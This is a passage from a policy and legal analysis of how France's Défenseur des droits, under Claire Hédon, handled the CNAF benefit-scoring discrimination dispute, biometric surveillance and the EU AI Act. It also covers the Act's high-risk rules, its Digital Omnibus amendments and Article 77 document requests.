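The claimants say the system is disproportionate because CNAF analyses intimate data on almost half the country to look for overpayments, a less weighty aim than fighting fraud. They also object to variables in older models, such as the number of days on which someone had logged in to the website. CNAF says that its variables relate directly to its purpose and that the claimants have not shown the system to be ineffective. Login data may well help to predict overpayments, but the court must also weigh that benefit against the intrusion. The claimants propose random checks, or criteria that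 staff draw up from known fraud schemes.

The dispute over indirect discrimination depends largely on who has to prove what. Under a French law of 2008, claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show an objective justification. CNAF argued that this rule applies only when there are identified victims. Hédon considered that the associations had presented enough facts to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, and that nobody could require them to describe exactly how the model worked when they had no means of seeing it.

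She concluded that CNAF "has not shown the absence of indirect discrimination" in its decision to use the scores. CNAF had not given enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to manage public money and fight fraud.

This is narrower than La Quadrature du Net's statement that she had "confirmed" serious discrimination. The claimants also say in their brief that she found no legitimate aim, but the passage they quote calls CNAF's aims legitimate. She objected that CNAF had not proved that its means were necessary.

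CNAF could still try to supply that proof. It told the court that, because of how the model is built, it tends to select low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects those with no income less often. It added that random checks, or checks aimed at the largest sums, would put different pressure on some groups. The claimants treat this as an admission. CNAF at least acknowledged that it chose among several ways of checking, each of which would affect different people. It would have to explain why its aims require the one it chose.

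The claimants also allege direct discrimination, because some variables concern family situation and about 95% of single parents registered with CNAF are women. CNAF replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. As the claimants point out, that does not justify using them to decide whom to investigate.

However, CNAF's own figures weaken the argument as a claim about sex. Single fathers made up about 1% of claimant households and 5% of score-based checks, so they seem to be at least as over-represented as single mothers. This suggests that the model selects single parents of either sex, which looks more like indirect discrimination against women. But French law also prohibits discrimination based on family situation, so the claim of direct discrimination does not depend on sex alone.

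### The secret that CNAF then published

For years the claimants could examine only old versions of the model, from 2010 and 2014. CNAF refused to release the current version, and in December 2022 the Cada accepted that disclosure could hamper fraud detection. CNAF then argued in court that the claimants had not proved anything about the current version. Hédon's argument about the burden of proof addressed this problem. Without it, an administration could lawfully keep a model secret and then win because nobody could describe it.

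On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of its new model, which it presented as more transparent in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). Five days later it filed a brief that still defended secrecy. It is hard to see how publishing the retired model would help fraudsters too much if publishing the one in use does not.

The claimants say that most of the imbalances in the table persist in the new model. They therefore asked the judges to end the scoring at least from January 2026 if all their other arguments failed. The court told them that written arguments would close at the end of that month, and they expected a hearing in the spring.

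### Click workers: a referral from CNIL

CNIL's president referred the click-worker case to Hédon. CNIL enforces data protection law, while Hédon's office can apply the wider law on discrimination. Her staff worked with researchers from the CNRS, France's national research centre, and she found unlawful differences in treatment based on nationality, origin, place of residence and the location of workers' bank accounts.

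The 2008 law lists the last two as protected grounds in their own right, although they may seem to be only proxies for origin. A worker who loses out because of where they bank therefore does not have to prove that the bank's location stood in for their nationality. This makes such a case easier to prove than one about Facebook's advertisements, where a woman has to show a pattern across thousands of users.

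### When the other side refuses

After Meta refused, Hédon could only publicize the case and pursue the slower route of an injunction and a special report. But anyone, including Global Witness, can buy the same advertisements again and check whether the audience has changed, so Meta could not settle the matter just by announcing a fix.

Nobody can run that test on CNAF by registering invented families for benefits. The published code lets outsiders calculate an imaginary family's score, but only CNAF's records show how many real families resemble it and what inspectors found when they visited. Hédon's observations were probably more useful than another recommendation would have been, because they gave the judges a reason to count the missing evidence against CNAF, and the judges can annul its refusal whether or not CNAF agrees.

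CNAF did cooperate on less contentious matters, making changes that help claimants but do not alter the scoring. After earlier recommendations from Hédon's office, it improved its benefit application form, which now lists the types of income to declare. Since November 2025, its letters to people facing a check must mention the charter setting out their rights.

In April 2026 the Défenseur des droits reported that all the benefit bodies it studied were not fully meeting their duty to tell people about algorithms. CNAF and the pension fund were late or still adding the information, while the national health insurance fund and the farming sector's fund disputed that the rules applied to them. Hédon's office answered that the rules apply whenever an algorithm helped select a file, and that a simple notice saying so would not reveal any protected secret. It left the question of whether such decisions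 are fully automated mainly to CNIL.

The same investigation examined how the health insurance fund checks people who receive subsidised top-up health cover. A learning system selects most of the files, and the fund then asks banks for a year of statements for everyone in the household, without asking the household first. Only about 8% of these checks find an anomaly; the CNAF dispute lacked a figure of this kind. Hédon's office recommended that the fund ask the people themselves before it goes to their banks.

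## What did Hédon want from AI regulation, and what role does the EU AI Act give the office?

The CNAF dispute depended heavily on figures that only CNAF had. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Défenseur des droits ask for documents about systems like CNAF's, although as of December 2026 few of those documents are mandatory yet. Hédon had been telling lawmakers what she wanted from AI regulation since 2021, when her main concern was facial recognition.

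### Faces, voices and the Olympics

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and in July the Défenseur des droits published *Biometrics* (2021), a report on software that analyses people's faces, voices or movements. Hédon was more worried about systems that search a crowd for wanted people or claim to detect a job candidate's nervousness than about software that confirms someone's identity, such as a phone's face unlock. People usually choose to use identity checks and notice when they fail, but those affected by the other systems may not know about them.

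Hédon's argument rested partly on face-matching errors. A system that is right 99.5% of the time would still be wrong about 500 people a day at a station with 100,000 passengers a day. In London, police acted on 22 matches that a human operator had judged credible, and 14 of them were wrong.

That argument weakens as the software improves, but Hédon's office also argued that a perfectly accurate system could discriminate, depending on where police used it. In the office's 2017 survey, 80% of young men perceived as black or Arab said police had checked their identity in the previous five years, compared with 16% of other respondents. (The report says these men were twenty times more likely to be checked, but that is a ratio of odds, and the rate was five times as high.) If police put the new cameras in the same neighbourhoods, the same men would face most of the new checks. Spreading the cameras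 evenly would partly meet this objection, but it would not address the report's concern that people who fear being identified may stay away from a demonstration or, if they are undocumented, from a hospital.

Parliament had already banned facial recognition on images from police drones, and Hédon wanted to extend the ban to body-worn and street cameras. If lawmakers allowed facial recognition on those cameras anyway, she wanted them to restrict it to the most serious offences, with a judge, CNIL or another competent body authorising each use for a limited time and place. The 2021 report mostly urged employers and other buyers to be sceptical of emotion detection. In a reform proposal, the Défenseur des droits (2023) asked for a legal ban on all biometric assessment of emotions.

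The 2021 report also cited the approaching Paris Olympics as a sign that France wanted to adopt identification technology. But the law Parliament passed for the Games in 2023 excluded facial recognition. It let police test software that detects events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag in camera footage.

The AI Act came close to Hédon's fallback position on police cameras. It bans police from identifying people remotely in public in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, which generally require prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. The Act restricts emotion recognition less than she wanted. It bans the technology at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, but shops may use it on customers if they follow other rules.

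### What equality bodies asked of Brussels

Hédon's office worked on the draft Act with Equinet, the network of European equality bodies to which it belongs. In their joint opinion, *Pour une IA européenne protectrice et garante du principe de non-discrimination* (2022), they objected that the draft treated AI too much like a consumer product. Under product safety law, a manufacturer checks a boiler before selling it, and an inspector steps in if boilers prove dangerous. Discrimination is harder to catch this way because its victims may never notice it.

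Equinet wanted victims to have a right to complain and obtain compensation, whatever the system's risk level. It also wanted a system's effect on equality to be assessed before and during its use, with outsiders taking part, and its risk level to be decided only after an assessment. This would catch dangerous uses that legislators had not thought of. But it would also make developers of fairly harmless software pay for an assessment to show it was harmless, which is a good reason to have a list of risky uses instead.

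The opinion also asked that supervisors be required to consult equality bodies. The draft only let these bodies request documents and, in some cases, technical tests, and Equinet predicted confusion and duplicated work. On 5 December 2023, during the final negotiations, Hédon made a further appeal with European partners and the CNCDH, France's national human rights commission. Indecosa's *Négociations sur le futur règlement sur l'IA* (2023) reproduces the appeal.

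The final Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether AI systems follow the rules. It also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. It contains no right to compensation. It is hard to say how much Hédon contributed to these outcomes. Equinet itself credited the European Parliament with strengthening fundamental rights protection and the member states' governments with adding the complaints procedure.

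### Which public systems are high-risk?

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those with uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. It also covers systems used for admission to schools and universities, for recruitment (including targeted job advertisements), and for many purposes in policing, immigration and justice.

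The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the system to infer from its inputs how to produce a result. Hédon's 2024 report describes learning algorithms as the basis of AI systems and cites Parcoursup as an example of an algorithm whose instructions people wrote in full. The Act therefore seems not to cover Parcoursup's central matching algorithm, although it classifies AI used for university admission as high-risk. The French disclosure rules in the CRPA apply to both kinds of algorithm.

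CNAF's scoring is harder to classify. The model's weights come from data on past files, which looks like inference, but CNAF could argue that a simple statistical formula is not AI. It could also argue that choosing whom to check is different from assessing eligibility. That argument seems weak, because one purpose of the checks is to reclaim benefits.

A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, makes this judgment itself. This exemption was one of Hédon's two worries about the Act in 2024. She had reason to worry, since administrations often describe their algorithms as only preparing an official's decision.

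However, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. CNAF's score does this, so CNAF could not use the filter. The filter matters more for software that handles files without evaluating anyone. Someone can lose a benefit if a program misreads the income on their payslip, even though the program may look like a clerical tool.

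In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Providers that use the filter must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons there. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning.

Hédon's other worry was that important details depended on technical standards that did not yet exist. For instance, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and the standards specify how to test for it. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the technical committees that write them can end up deciding how much error is acceptable. The standards were late, and the EU gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

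### Oversight and explanations

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

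This resembles the test of human intervention in Hédon's 2024 report, but it lacks some of the detail she wanted. She asked administrations to define what the official checks and how much time and staff the checks require. Without that detail, an administration could buy software with a good override button but give officials only thirty seconds to review each file.

Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system on the list, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This adds fairly little for people using French public services, because the CRPA already entitles them to the data and weights applied in their case, but it adds more for people dealing with private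 employers, which the CRPA does not cover.

### What the Omnibus delayed

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including Articles 77 and 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

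As of December 2026, the right to an explanation formally applies, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The 2030 deadline matters most for benefits. If CNAF's current model counts as high-risk, CNAF has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design after 2 December 2027. CNAF replaced its model in January 2026, so it could plausibly redesign it again before 2030.

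In its 2021 biometrics report, the office criticised organisations for considering only data protection rights when they assessed the impact of their data processing. The Omnibus also lets public bodies reuse parts of those assessments when they assess fundamental rights. This saves work, but the new assessments may also overlook other rights, such as protection from discrimination.

The other change is more helpful. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to other kinds of AI. If no other data would work, a benefits fund could therefore use health data to test whether its scores disadvantage disabled people, though it does not have to run that test.

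### How a request under Article 77 works

Article 77 gives powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Its original wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, let them request the documents the Act required for listed high-risk systems. They only had to inform the market surveillance authority.

Since the Omnibus, they must send the request to that authority, which adds an intermediary. The authority must, "without undue delay", hand over the documents and, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or the organisation using the system. But the new wording covers any information or documentation held under the Act, not only that on high-risk systems, and obliges both sides to cooperate. Equinet had asked for organised cooperation of this kind in 2022. The Omnibus also leaves intact any power a body already has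 to question an organisation directly, so the Défenseur des droits keeps its powers under French law.

Suppose that in 2031 a benefits fund uses a machine-learning system to choose households for checks, and several single mothers complain. The office could start by questioning the fund. If the answers were inadequate, it would ask the market surveillance authority for the system's technical documentation and the fund's assessment of how the system affects fundamental rights. The office would have to show that it needed these documents to do its job, which in this case would be investigating possible discrimination.

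If the documentation gives the system's accuracy for men and women but not for single parents, the office could make a reasoned request for technical testing. Holistic AI's *Article 77*, a copy of the amended text, shows that the office can request testing only for high-risk systems, and only when the documents are not enough to tell whether someone has breached fundamental rights law. The authority would have to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the office closely.

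One test would be to take the files of 1,000 couples with children, remove the second parent from each and leave everything else unchanged. If the system selected 60 of the original files and 120 of the altered ones, single parenthood alone would have doubled the chance of selection. The fund might still be able to justify this, so the office would also want to know how often real checks on single parents and on couples with children had found an overpayment.

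Article 77 does not let the office fine the fund or switch the system off, and confidentiality rules limit what it can tell the mothers. The office would have to use its usual powers or persuade the market surveillance authority to act.

For AI built into very large online platforms, the Omnibus makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only supervisor under the Act. In a case like the one about Facebook's job advertisements, a French request for documents about the system would presumably have to go to the AI Office.

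### Who would answer the request in France?

Member states had to publish a list of their Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. France named the Défenseur des droits, CNIL and the DGCCRF (the government's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate), according to Bird & Bird's *Is there a specific enacted legislation regulating AI in your jurisdiction?*.

Choosing the market surveillance authorities took longer. In a draft scheme of 9 September 2025, the DGCCRF and the DGE, the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, proposed dividing the work among existing regulators (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). CNIL would enforce most of the bans on biometric practices and share enforcement of the social scoring ban with the DGCCRF. *EU AI Act Implementation* counts seventeen authorities in the draft and calls the arrangement complex, though most companies would deal with regulators they already know.

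That September, Mondaq reported that the scheme still needed Parliament's approval. The Omnibus has made this law more important to the Défenseur des droits, because the office can no longer use Article 77 to request documents directly from the organisation that holds them. Without a designated authority for benefits systems, the office would have nobody to send its request to and would have to rely on its older French powers.

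The office would also need people who can read technical documentation and propose a useful test. The draft scheme gives the market surveillance authorities a shared pool of experts from the national cybersecurity agency and PEReN, the state's centre for expertise on digital regulation. The Act requires governments to give those authorities adequate staff and money, but has no equivalent rule for Article 77 bodies. Some outside help is available, including a report and policy guidelines from a Council of Europe project for equality bodies on the use of AI.

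Hédon had little to do with the office's new powers, since France would have had to list its equality body whoever was running it. But she chose to work on the subject before the law required it. The 2021 report was partly an attempt to anticipate complaints, and by the time the Act gave her office a right to documents, her staff had spent several years working out what to ask for.
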